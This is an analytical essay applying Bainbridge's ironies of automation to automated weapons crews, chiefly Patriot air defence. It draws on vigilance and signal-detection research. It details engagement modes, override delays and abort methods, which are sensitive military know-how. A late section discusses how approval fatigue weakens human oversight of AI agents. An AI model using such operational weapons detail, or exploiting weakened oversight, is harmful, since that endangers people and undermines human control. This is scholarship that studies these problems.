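# The ironies of automation and the crews of automated weapons

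## How automated weapons are crewed

The ironies of automation are the ways automating a task can enlarge the human problems its designers hoped to remove. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge named them in 1983 when writing about industrial processes, but the idea also applies to weapons that find, follow and attack targets largely by themselves while a crew watches. Air and missile defence crews have worked with such weapons for about half a century, and drone crews for less time. Armed forces expect someone in the crew to step in when the weapon goes wrong. That person must notice the fault, still have the skill to act on it, and have time to do so.

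Much of the evidence on whether people can do this comes from Patriot, the U.S. Army's main air and missile defence system. Eighteen countries own it or have agreed to buy it, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A watch at a Patriot post is mostly routine. *Senior air defense Soldiers stress crews during evaluations*, an article from DVIDS, the U.S. military's media service, describes a night crew running maintenance checks, sending up reports and watching monitors for the red blips that mark airborne threats. On most nights none appear. When one does, the crew may have as little as 30 seconds to decide whether to engage it, a Patriot lieutenant told White in *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, described the work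 as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" in an email that the Army psychologist John Hawley received in 2004 and quotes in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

### The crew and the posts above it

The crew sits in the engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a truck. During an air battle, the station is the only part of the battery with people in it; the radar and launchers stand some distance away and work by remote control. CSIS describes three main jobs inside. The tactical control officer approves targets and checks them against the rules of engagement. The tactical control assistant, an enlisted soldier, gives the launch command, and a communications operator maintains the links with headquarters and the other batteries.

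Crew members usually have limited experience. The 15 operators interviewed for *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) averaged 2.9 years with Patriot, and the eight trainers averaged 13. The assistant's specialist course lasts almost 20 weeks (U.S. Army, *MOS 14E*, 2019).

The next level up is the battalion's post, called the information and coordination central. According to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a tactical director and an assistant run it from two consoles. They oversee up to six batteries, settle disagreements between batteries about what a target is, and can order a particular battery to fire. An Army brigade and an Air Force control centre are above the battalion. An Army officer at one such centre told AFCENT, the Air Force's command for the Middle East, that he matches a hostile track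 against other data and then relays it to the Patriot units. When Hawley wrote in 2017, the Air Force held the authority to approve any Patriot shot. A chain of people therefore checks the weapon's use, and the people who can see the most airspace usually don't operate the launch switch.

### From detection to launch

An engagement proceeds through detection, tracking, classification, identification, decision and launch, with a last chance to abort. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual for Patriot units, describes the division of labour in unusual detail. Much of the hardware has changed since, but Hawley describes the same two engagement modes thirty years later.

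Detection and tracking are automatic. The radar steers its beam electronically across an assigned sector, and when it detects an object, the computer opens a track, which is a running record of the object's position, speed and assigned identity. The battalion's computer then checks whether another battery is already following the same object. An operator can narrow the search or drop a track, though the Army advises crews not to change the search sector.

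The machine also classifies the object as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. The crew can question the result. A mistake at this stage affects every later step, as it did in 2003, when Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft after the system had reported missiles that did not exist. The military calls such an attack on one's own or allied forces fratricide.

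Identification, the sorting of friend from enemy, has a separate switch from the engagement mode. The operator identifies each track when the switch is on manual. On automatic, the software scores the track, adding points for friendly behaviour, such as keeping to a safe corridor, and subtracting them for hostile signs, such as jamming or entering a prohibited zone. It recalculates the score every few seconds and labels the track friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. The crew or the battalion chooses one of three fixed sets of point values, for peacetime, rising tension or war. A correct reply to an encrypted radio challenge overrides the score and marks the aircraft a "true friend". The operator can overrule most other labels.

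Next the computer works out which targets it may shoot at and in what order. Commanders set a weapons control status for each zone. Under "hold" the system engages nothing automatically. Under "tight" it may engage hostile tracks, and under "free" it may also engage unknown ones. In automatic mode, "free" therefore allows it to fire on an object that neither a person nor the software has classified as hostile. For each eligible target, the computer subtracts the interceptor's flight time from the time the target needs to reach the defended place. If an aircraft is 70 seconds from an airfield and the interceptor needs 45, the system has 25 seconds left in which to launch. The computer uses these figures and the priority planners have given each defended place to rank the targets in a queue, and it updates the queue once a second.

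The two engagement modes are the same up to the decision to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the weapon fires only after an operator authorises the engagement, so the assistant works down the queue and presses a switch for each target. In automatic mode, the system works down the queue itself and fires at targets that meet its criteria unless an operator stops it. The crew can still engage a target manually, but it mainly watches.

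The time a crew has to veto an engagement depends partly on a preset delay, listed in the 1987 manual as "operator override time". A target must stay on the queue for this long, from 0 to 30 seconds, before the system may engage it automatically. A dash on the display shows that only this delay is preventing the shot. A 30-second delay gives the crew a brief chance to investigate a doubtful track, but a setting of zero guarantees them no time to do so.

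Before launch the computer picks a launcher, reserves radar time to guide the missile and sends the target one last radio challenge. The right encrypted answer cancels the shot. If the challenge equipment is out of order, the computer skips this check. After launch an operator can still abort the missile. One drastic method, mentioned in the 1987 manual, is to switch off the radar's transmissions, which destroys every missile in the air and loses every track.

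Accounts differ on which mode crews were meant to use. In its 1987 manual, the U.S. Army called automatic the preferred mode because it expected future battles to be intense. Hawley, who worked on Patriot studies before the system was fielded in 1984, recalls that the first tactical guidance was not to use automatic mode. The guidance may have changed in those three years, or parts of the Army may have disagreed; Hawley mentions a school of thought that favoured automatic operation from the start. The argument is mostly over for ballistic missiles, since he accepts that such engagements are too fast and too complicated for a person to direct each step.

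The consequences of the two possible errors also affect the choice. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) compare failing to launch, which could kill thousands of people, with launching at a friendly aircraft, which would kill fewer than ten. A crew that believes its base is under chemical attack has a strong reason to let the machine fire.

### Other weapons, other crews

Other automated weapons are crewed differently from Patriot. In a warship's combat information centre, a larger team of sailors watches separate consoles for aircraft, surface ships and electronic signals, and reports to an officer who can release weapons on the captain's behalf. The extra people can catch errors, but they also have to share the same understanding of the situation.

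Short-range guns such as the American Phalanx leave the crew far less to do once an engagement has begun. In automatic mode the gun searches, tracks and fires within seconds, so the crew mainly decides when to switch that mode on. Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, predicts where each rocket will land and normally does not fire at those heading for open ground, so its operators supervise a selection the computer has already made.

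A pilot and a sensor operator control a large remotely piloted aircraft such as the Reaper from a ground station that may be on another continent. Software flies much of the route, but the crew picks the target and releases the weapon, often after hours of watching. The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by hand over a video link all the way to the target. If jamming cuts the link, some newer models can lock on and fly the last stretch without the pilot, who then cannot call the drone back.

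### Terms for the supervisor's job

Human-factors researchers call the Patriot crew's task supervisory control. The crew sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when needed, instead of operating it directly. A person is "in the loop" when the system cannot complete its task without a human action, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode. A person "on the loop" watches a system that will go ahead unless stopped, as in automatic mode. Hawley treats "on the loop" as another name for supervisory control. Drzymala and colleagues use a broader definition that includes setting up the system before a battle and adapting it to new conditions. Their definition is more useful for Patriot because so much depends on the zones, point sets and delays that people choose before the first target appears. A takeover is any human intervention in an automated engagement, from vetoing one shot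 to running the whole engagement by hand.

*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level five the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six it gives the operator a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. Patriot's two modes fit these levels fairly well, though an override time of zero moves automatic mode towards level seven, at which the computer acts and then informs the operator. The two modes are close together on the scale, but moving to automatic mode changes the crew's job from making each decision to catching the rare bad one.

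To catch an error, the crew needs situation awareness: knowing what is present, what it means and what it will probably do next. An officer has situation awareness if he sees a fast track descending towards the base, recognises it as a returning jet with a broken transponder, and expects it to turn for the runway. The display does not always make this easy. On the consoles of 1987, the computer kept re-sorting its queue of targets, but the operator saw the old order until he pressed a switch. The only warning was a blinking track number.

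Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually after it has long worked well. A crew that has seen the computer classify a thousand tracks correctly may stop comparing the label "missile" with the object's height and speed. Automation bias means accepting a machine's recommendation, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking the evidence oneself. An assistant shows this bias by firing at the first target in the queue because it is first, or by dismissing a radioed warning because no alert has appeared on the screen. Complacency and automation bias overlap considerably in practice.

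### Larger raids and the promise of human control

Air defence has been moving towards automation for decades, mainly because of the targets it faces. Hawley and colleagues argue that targets approach so fast, and air battles are so complex, that there is no alternative to automatic data processing. Even Hawley, who became more sceptical of automation over 35 years with Patriot, thinks a high degree of it is necessary against a saturation attack, in which so many missiles arrive that people approving each shot would fall behind.

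On 23 June 2025 Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, and American and Qatari Patriot batteries defeated the attack, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025). General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he believed it was the largest single Patriot engagement in American history. About 44 American soldiers, none older than 28, had two minutes to respond, according to Israel National News's report on his briefing. Caine asked his audience to imagine being the tactical director, a first lieutenant aged 25 or 26 who was "the sole person responsible to defend this base," as quoted by Fox News.

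The crew's job is still changing. The Army is linking Patriot to a new command network, the Integrated Battle Command System, which lets a battery complete an engagement using targeting data from other sensors, according to CSIS. A crew may then have to judge a track that its own radar did not produce. The Army also plans to enlarge its Patriot force by a quarter, according to The War Zone's *Overworked U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter*, and will have to find and train people for the new consoles.

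Official policy still relies on these crews. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called for an operating protocol with more human oversight and control of Patriot's major actions. By then the United States had for some years required "positive human control" of its air and missile defence systems. Hawley writes that nobody has ever clearly defined the phrase, and that in his experience developers and commanders have been content to call the requirement met with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

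## Bainbridge's argument, applied to weapons crews

A policy that relies on a person at the console assumes that the person can do something useful there. Bainbridge challenged that assumption in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants with a few examples from aircraft cockpits. She criticised the usual division of labour in an automated plant, in which the machine handles normal running and a person takes over when conditions become abnormal.

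Some of Bainbridge's premises are close to logical truths, and no experiment could overturn them. Others are claims about how people learn, forget and pay attention, so evidence could show that they are false or hold only for certain jobs. Premises of both kinds apply to weapons crews, though some fit better than others.

### Leftover tasks

Bainbridge wrote that designers may regard operators as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to remove them. The operator keeps whatever tasks the designer cannot work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone perform them. Bainbridge added that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems, but she gave no figures because people who had collected such data were reluctant to publish them.

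A Patriot crew's tasks are mixed in this way. Before a battle, someone must choose corridors, point values and delays. During the battle, the crew may have to decide within seconds whether the software has mislabelled an aircraft, and in semi-automatic mode they also press a switch for every target. Practice at pressing the switch probably does little to improve how they judge doubtful tracks.

If a designer automates every task possible, people necessarily get the remaining tasks. The claim that those tasks are arbitrary and poorly supported is empirical, and it could be false of a weapon whose designers had planned the crew's job as carefully as the software.

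### Skill, knowledge and the working picture

Taking over a process by hand requires manual skill. In studies Bainbridge cited of operators moving a plant to a new output level, experienced operators made few adjustments and the output changed smoothly, while inexperienced operators made it swing around the target. She wrote that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when. An expert operator who has spent a long time monitoring may therefore perform like a beginner. His clumsy corrections add to his workload and make it hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from his own actions. He also usually takes over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

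Strauch, in a 2017 article also titled *Ironies of Automation*, describes a cruise-ship accident that followed this pattern. The captain and his deputy had given the automatic steering system the wrong sea conditions and widened its steering limits, then left the bridge to the second mate. When the ship's turns grew alarming, he switched to manual steering and made the swings worse, until the ship heeled 24 degrees. Of the 4,454 people aboard, 298 were injured. The mate did what Bainbridge had predicted, but lost skill may not have been the main reason. He did not know what settings the other two had entered, so he was trying to correct a problem without knowing its cause.

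Patriot crews do not steer interceptors by hand, so their work has no exact equivalent of the fine control that Bainbridge described. Their manual skill is console work: selecting a track, calling up its height and speed, changing its identity or stopping an engagement before the time runs out. The pilot of a large drone is closer to Bainbridge's plant operator, because he may have to take back the flying from software. Skill decay needs to be tested in both cases, and skill at steering may fade at a different rate from skill at a sequence of switch actions.

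An operator facing an unfamiliar fault has to invent a response, which requires an understanding of the process as well as manual skill. Bainbridge argued that people retrieve such knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they acquire it only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practical exercises leaves them with facts they will not understand well or remember.

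Air defence offers little of that feedback. A soldier may have learned how a ballistic missile's path differs from an aircraft's, yet seldom have had to use that knowledge to check a label on the screen in a real engagement. Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense Command*, borrowed a related point from research on air traffic control: choosing from a computer's list of solutions takes less understanding than working out a solution oneself. A Patriot assistant working through a ready-made queue is in much the same position. Bainbridge's "only" may be too strong, though, because a good simulator can provide both use and feedback outside combat.

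She also reported a worry that the first generation of automated plants was "riding on their skills", meaning the skills of the former manual operators who monitored the plants, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. Hawley and colleagues ask readers to imagine an airline that taught its pilots to use only the automatic controls, and then had those controls fail during a landing. Real airline pilots have some protection because most learn on simple aircraft without automation and work their way up, as Strauch notes. A recruit who goes straight to the Patriot course has no such apprenticeship. Soldiers who brought habits from older weapons to Patriot in 1984 have retired. If the worry was justified, crews should have become worse at catching the system's errors as that generation left. Testing this would require comparable results from crews of the 1980s and today.

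Even a knowledgeable operator needs to know what is happening now. Bainbridge noted that someone in active control has in mind conclusions and predictions about the process, not just raw readings. These take time to develop, so manual operators used to enter the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator who must act at once has only minimal information to use.

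For a Patriot crew, the working picture might include which friendly flights are due back, which neighbouring radar has been producing false tracks, and where the jamming is. A crew can assemble some of this during a quiet watch, but not after a target appears if it then has only 30 seconds, compared with the 15 to 30 minutes that Bainbridge's operators allowed themselves. Less time clearly permits less checking. Whether supervisors start with a poorer picture than people in active control is an empirical question, and better displays might change the answer.

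### Watching for faults and checking decisions

Citing the psychologist Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults was "humanly impossible". A night watch in front of an empty Patriot display fits her description, but "impossible" may be too strong, since people may do this kind of monitoring poorly rather than not at all.

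An alarm is the obvious remedy, but someone must then notice when the alarm itself has failed, and a silent alarm is no easier to watch than a steady dial. In principle, every added alarm has the same problem, though extra alarms can still make a complete miss much rarer. Plant managers also tried making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Calling a supervisor helps only if the supervisor has kept in practice.

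A pipeline spill in Michigan in 2010 shows how calling in a supervisor can fail. According to Strauch, operators in a control room in Edmonton, Canada, misread the alarms for more than 17 hours. The supervisors they called in accepted the same wrong diagnosis, and more than 800,000 gallons of oil escaped. A Patriot battery would refer a doubtful track to its battalion. The battalion's opinion is useful if it has other evidence, but much less useful if it is looking at the same false track.

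Bainbridge's most serious objection was that the operator must check a machine installed because it decides better than he does. A computer can weigh more factors than a person, faster and by more exact criteria, so the operator cannot confirm in real time that it is following its rules. He can only judge whether its decision seems acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be trusted to overrule the computer. She called this monitoring "an impossible task". No crew could repeat the scoring and ranking that Patriot's computer does throughout a battle.

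This argument rests almost entirely on logic, and it proves less than it seems to. It shows that an operator can't check the computer by redoing its calculation, but he may still be able to check it using information the computer lacks. For example, he may know from the radio that friendly jets are returning on a track's bearing. Hawley and colleagues make a compatible point when they say that people add little to a fully determined task and potentially much more to an ambiguous one. A crew's value as a check therefore depends heavily on whether independent information reaches the console in time.

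Bainbridge suggested that where a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if this makes it somewhat less efficient. A missile defence crew rarely has time for the slower pace.

### The cost of success

Bainbridge also ranked monitoring among the worst types of work, because it is very boring and carries great responsibility but gives people no chance to acquire or maintain the abilities that the responsibility demands. She knew of one plant where the operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. A Patriot crew with no targets cannot relieve its boredom that way.

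Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training. This follows from her earlier premises, since operators who learn through practice but get almost none on the job need to practice elsewhere. The conclusion holds only while a person is expected to intervene. An army could avoid the expense by removing the crew's role, but Bainbridge thought the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human component. An army might therefore keep people at the console to make a weapon acceptable, without paying for the training that would make them effective.

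Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. According to Hawley and colleagues, the boards that investigated the 2003 Patriot shootdowns similarly criticised a training system that emphasised "rote drills" over high-level judgement.

### Hawley's version for air defence

Hawley was applying these ideas to air defence long before those shootdowns. His 1994 report, written for the U.S. Army Research Institute, describes a simulator on which he planned to test how crews work with different amounts of automation. The contract ended for lack of money before the experiments began, so his argument rests on theory and other people's research.

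Hawley and colleagues set out the full analogy in 2005, treating an air battle as a process to be controlled. Displays show the state of the system and its surroundings, the operator interprets them and decides, and his actions at the controls change what the displays show next. Supervisory control puts a computer between the operator and the process.

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed dividing work by giving people the tasks they do best and machines the rest. As machines improved, many designers adopted a simpler rule, "let the machine do it", and left people with the tasks that were too hard or too expensive to automate. This can leave people with what Hawley and colleagues call an "unreasonable" set of tasks, which demands too much work or too little. They think too little may be the more troublesome. An air defence crew can experience both in one night, when a raid follows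 hours of idleness.

A set of tasks can also be unreasonable because it is incoherent. To predict what a system will do, people need a mental model of how its inputs lead to its outputs, and they struggle to form one when their tasks have no visible logic. If an assistant's routine job is to press a switch whenever the software presents a target, the job gives him no reason to learn how the software chose that target, even though he is supposed to catch bad choices. Bainbridge complained that the tasks automation leaves to people are arbitrary, and this explains how that arbitrariness could make it harder for them to take over later.

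Hawley used the same reasoning against Patriot's semi-automatic mode. Some researchers had proposed automating less than technology allowed, so that operators would have something meaningful to do. He saw semi-automatic mode as a poor attempt at this. Pressing switches in response to the machine's decisions, he wrote, differs little from making rote entries in a log. A person can indeed do either without thinking, but a missing log entry changes nothing in the plant, whereas a switch left unpressed prevents the shot. Semi-automatic mode therefore protects a friendly aircraft when an inattentive operator does nothing, but it does not make him examine the targets he approves.

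Hawley was more hopeful about flexible automation, which would let crews hand tasks to the computer and take them back as the battle changed. But he conceded that nobody had shown that operators would choose sensibly or that occasional manual work would preserve their skills. He cited a simulated air defence experiment that Leonard Adelman and colleagues published in 1993. An expert system helped operators concentrate on the most urgent cases, but they handled less critical, still important cases worse than they did without it.

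He also asked how much the Army would pay for skilled people at the lower levels of command as a backup to the machine. The answer depends partly on how likely those people are to succeed when they intervene. An army that doubts they will succeed has little reason to pay for them, but they probably won't succeed without the training.

### Where a weapon differs from a plant

The analogy is weakest when nobody understands the fault. Bainbridge advised automatic shutdown if shutting down a process is simple and inexpensive. A chemical plant can often stop while its operators investigate. The nearest equivalent for a weapon is to hold fire, which is safe if the track is a friendly aircraft but may be disastrous if it is an incoming missile.

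Bainbridge did allow for processes that cannot simply stop, and gave an aircraft in flight as an example. Her advice depended on speed:

- Operators can shut a process down by hand if it will tolerate several minutes' delay while they work out what is happening.
- With somewhat faster failures, they may be able to buy time with thoroughly practised responses. If there are too many actions for the time available, the machine must perform some of them.
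- For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, a reliable automatic response is necessary, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

An unidentified aircraft may leave a crew enough time to use one of the slower methods. A ballistic missile usually does not, so the last rule applies, and it supports automatic engagement. But that rule also covers the weapon's own errors. If the software can mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile and fire before anyone can investigate, by Bainbridge's standard the protection against that mistake must also be automatic and reliable. Patriot's final radio challenge before launch is a safeguard of this type, provided its equipment is working.

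Her instruction not to build is harder to apply to weapons. A company loses its product if it gives up a dangerous process, but a country that gives up a missile defence still faces the missiles. The country has to compare the weapon's errors with the damage it would suffer undefended, and that comparison can justify a weapon whose failures would be intolerable in a factory.

A plant also has no enemy, and ordinarily nobody designs its faults to deceive the operator. An attacker can choose the hour, jam the radar, imitate friendly behaviour or send more targets than the crew can handle. A long record of correct classifications is weak evidence about the next raid, because the attacker may have looked for a case that the software gets wrong. This makes complacency more dangerous than in a plant. It also strengthens Bainbridge's warning that trainers cannot simulate unknown faults and should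 teach general strategies. However, war often brings some warning, and monotony is less of a problem for a crew that has had several raids in a week.

A plant runs all the time, so a manual operator practises every day, and automating the plant takes that practice away. An air defence crew in peacetime has almost nothing to shoot at, whether its weapon is manual or automatic. Much of its inexperience therefore comes from peace, which weakens the case against automation. To show that automation makes matters worse, researchers would have to compare crews with similar training and equally few real engagements, but different amounts of automation.

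### Later assessments

Strauch, a former accident investigator at the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board, wrote in 2017 that the ironies were still unresolved and would probably remain so. No designer can guarantee that a complex system will never fail, so companies and regulators keep people available, and those people face the problems that Bainbridge described. Strauch pointed to three airliner accidents, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, in which pilots relied on an automatic throttle to control their speed and failed to monitor the speed during the approach. Pilots kept making this error even though the aviation industry studies its accidents closely and circulates the findings.

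Strauch added further ironies. Automation can hide an operator's weaknesses. One airline captain who had twice failed qualifying flights relied on the autopilot for instrument approaches, until he let his speed fall too low in bad weather in 1994. Manufacturers also add functions faster than companies train people to use them, so operators can qualify on a system they don't fully understand. Patriot has many settings, which makes this a plausible problem for its crews. However, Strauch's cases come from accident reports, which seldom cover operators who catch a fault in time, so they show that these failures happen but not how often operators succeed.

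Strauch also provided the best evidence that weighs against Bainbridge's argument. When she wrote, the United States commonly had two or three major air transport accidents a year. As of 2017, the country's two most recent fatal airline accidents were in 2013 and 2009. He credited more reliable equipment, better procedures, closer oversight, improved training, and automatic warnings of high ground and other aircraft.

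Automation can make people worse at taking over and still make the whole system safer. Suppose an old weapon misidentifies 100 tracks a year and its crew misses 30 of those errors. A newer weapon makes only 10 errors, and its less practised crew misses 6. The crew is now twice as likely to miss an error, but the number of missed errors has fallen by four-fifths. The benefit depends on the error rate staying low. If an enemy finds a way to provoke 100 errors again, the same crew will miss 60.

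Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to a different assumption, that variation in human performance is a defect. They argue that engineers tend to see it this way and use training, procedures and automation to reduce it. They regard the variation as indispensable because working conditions never quite match what designers imagined. In one study they cite, anaesthetic teams had to reconfigure a new monitoring display before every operation to make it usable, and came to call the result the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker also reject what they call the substitution principle, the belief that a machine can replace a person in one task without unintended effects on the rest of the work. They note that Bainbridge did not address this principle explicitly.

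If they are right, a count of dramatic takeovers will understate what weapons crews contribute. An operator who notices an outdated corridor and has it corrected may prevent a bad engagement that nobody hears about. But departures from procedure can also do harm, and an improvised decision to fire can kill a friendly pilot. Their argument is conceptual and does not establish how often such departures help.

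Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, built on Bainbridge's insight with a prediction she calls the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to notice critical information and take over successfully. Endsley, a former chief scientist of the U.S. Air Force, attributes this out-of-the-loop problem to poor displays, lapses of vigilance, complacency and a loss of mental engagement.

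She then listed five ironies specific to artificial intelligence. The first, that AI is still not very intelligent, described the systems of early 2023 and is now out of date. Two others are more relevant to weapons: people struggle to understand software that has learned from data, especially if it keeps changing, and its biases may be invisible even to its developers. Patriot's operators already had some of this difficulty. Hawley pointed out in 1994 that programmers had written much of the system's logic into the software, where operators could not see it. An engineer can still read written rules like these, but a drone's learned target recogniser may contain no comparable rules.

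Another of her ironies is that capable AI makes people worse at compensating for its shortcomings, partly because they misjudge their own awareness. She cites an analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they actually were. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46 percent believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45 percent reported more complacency. A weapons crew's confidence that it understands the situation is therefore weak evidence that it does. The last irony concerns AI that communicates in natural language. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley explains that people find it hard to judge a fluent system that mixes correct facts with errors and does not reveal its sources. A crew might have the same difficulty if a future console explained its tracks in confident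 sentences.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the argument to software agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. They contend that "oversight degrades the overseer" because users have to approve so many actions that they stop examining them, and lose the skills they need to judge the agent's work as they come to rely on it. This goes further than Bainbridge, who blamed the lack of practice and feedback more than the act of supervising. Theirs is a position paper, and some of its evidence consists of self-reports and early studies. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they unfold.

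A Patriot assistant approving targets one after another during a large raid is like the user of such an agent. On an ordinary night the two differ, because the assistant has nothing to approve and the danger comes from making too few decisions. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which tired users approve poor work and developers then train the agent on those approvals. A weapon would have this problem only if its developers trained it on crews' decisions.

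One check they propose, planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether its user catches them, conflicts with Bainbridge's advice. She thought it was a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. The risk is greater on a live air defence watch, where an operator who suspects that a track is a planted test may hesitate over a real missile.

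## Experiments on watchkeeping, from wartime radar to air defence consoles

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit from research that began during the Second World War. Radar observers on British aircraft flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching for the blips of German submarines. They were thoroughly trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a 1993 review of monitoring research for tank crews. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

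### The clock test

Mackworth wanted to find the best length for a radar operator's shift. He replaced the radar set with a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white face, one step every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which the participant had to report. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (2022) puts the rate at 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one in every 100 movements. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, or one in 150. At either rate, skips were far more common than hostile missiles are on a Patriot display.

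Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a 30-minute rest between them. Accuracy dropped by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then fell more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement, and its size varies with the task. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, redraw early results from three laboratories. In one, detections fell from about 85 percent to about 75 percent, and in the other two they fell from roughly 70 percent to just over 50. People also get slower. In a 1958 experiment by McCormack, responses took longer as a watch of 40 to 50 minutes went on, then sped up again after an interruption.

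Mackworth found that a half-hour rest restored performance completely, and that telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline. In another version of the experiment, participants watched the clock while waiting for a telephone call. Waiting made them perform worse overall, but when the call came after an hour, with a message urging them to try harder, their performance rose sharply.

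The telephone call probably worked at least partly because it interrupted the task. Mackworth gave another group a second board showing an aircraft that would enter a "danger zone" after an hour, and told them to be on high alert and expect more signals at that point. They did no better, so encouragement alone may not explain the recovery after the call.

### Missing a signal and declining to report it

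An observer may stop reporting signals because he has become worse at telling them from ordinary events, or because he notices them as well as before but wants more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, which researchers began applying to watchkeeping in the early 1960s, offers a way to distinguish between these causes.

The theory treats an observer's evidence as a single quantity that varies from moment to moment. Signals usually produce more evidence than ordinary events do, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the amount of evidence at which the observer starts to say yes. As Gawron explains in *The Watching* (2019), a stricter criterion produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

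Suppose an observer at first reports 80 percent of signals and raises a false alarm on 20 percent of ordinary events. An hour later the figures are 60 percent and 8 percent. His sensitivity is about 1.7 both times, so he sees as well as before but has become more cautious. If his detections had fallen to 60 percent while his false alarms stayed at 20 percent, his sensitivity would have dropped to about 1.1.

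The two problems need different remedies. An observer who has lost sensitivity needs a brighter or longer-lasting signal, a sound to go with it, or a reference mark for comparison. Encouraging him to report more would mainly add false alarms. An observer who has become too cautious may see a blip and decide not to report it, and a brighter display does little to change that. He needs to know how often signals actually occur and that nobody will punish him for an honest mistake.

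Some caution is reasonable. Researchers express the criterion as β, which compares how likely the evidence would be if a signal were present with how likely it would be if none were. Gawron gives the best value as:

β = [P(no signal) ÷ P(signal)] × [(value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

If signals are as common as ordinary events and both kinds of mistake matter equally, the best β is 1. If only one event in 1,000 is a signal, the best β rises to 999, so the observer should report a signal only when the evidence is overwhelming. An observer who becomes stricter as he learns how rare signals are may therefore be following the rule correctly, even though he misses more of them. Giving misses more weight in the formula lowers the best β, so that fewer signals are missed.

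Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about how much of the vigilance decrement comes from people growing more cautious about reporting a signal. In 1977 John Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, reviewed about 30 recent applications of the theory and concluded that people consistently became more cautious. This often explained the whole decrement, and where sensitivity did fall significantly, it fell by about a fifth. But in 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity had declined in the great majority.

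Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many of these losses of sensitivity were illusions. People make almost no false alarms in an easy task. If they become more cautious, their detections fall but their false alarms can hardly fall further, so the calculation shows a loss of sensitivity that never happened. To test this, the researchers asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals in a series of words. One group also saw the names of other animals, which tempted them into more false alarms. The researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to these lures and found that participants had become more cautious but no less sensitive.

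The observer may also have stopped attending altogether. McCarley and Yamani varied the strength of the signals in a 2021 experiment and found evidence of lower sensitivity, greater caution and more frequent lapses. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the same method to a large earlier data set, they found evidence of lapses instead of the apparent loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses of sensitivity are false but see no good reason to dismiss them all. The distinction matters for a weapons crew because an alarm sound might help an operator who isn't looking at the screen, while a brighter blip or a looser criterion would not.

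### Worn-out attention or too little to do

Theories of why performance falls have often had opposite practical implications. According to the understimulation theory, a dull task lowers alertness, so extra activity should help. Extra activity should hurt performance if resource theory is right, because continuous watching is then hard work that uses up attention faster than the person can restore it.

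Experiments on the pace of events mostly favour resource theory. People detect fewer signals when ordinary events come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. In a 1979 experiment, Raja Parasuraman played participants either 15 or 30 sounds a minute for 45 minutes. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, and others for a tone slightly louder than usual, which meant remembering the usual loudness. All four groups reported signals less often as time passed, but sensitivity fell only in the group that had both the fast pace and the memory task. Designers of air defence consoles could apply this by showing a track's earlier speed beside its present speed, so that operators don't have to remember it.

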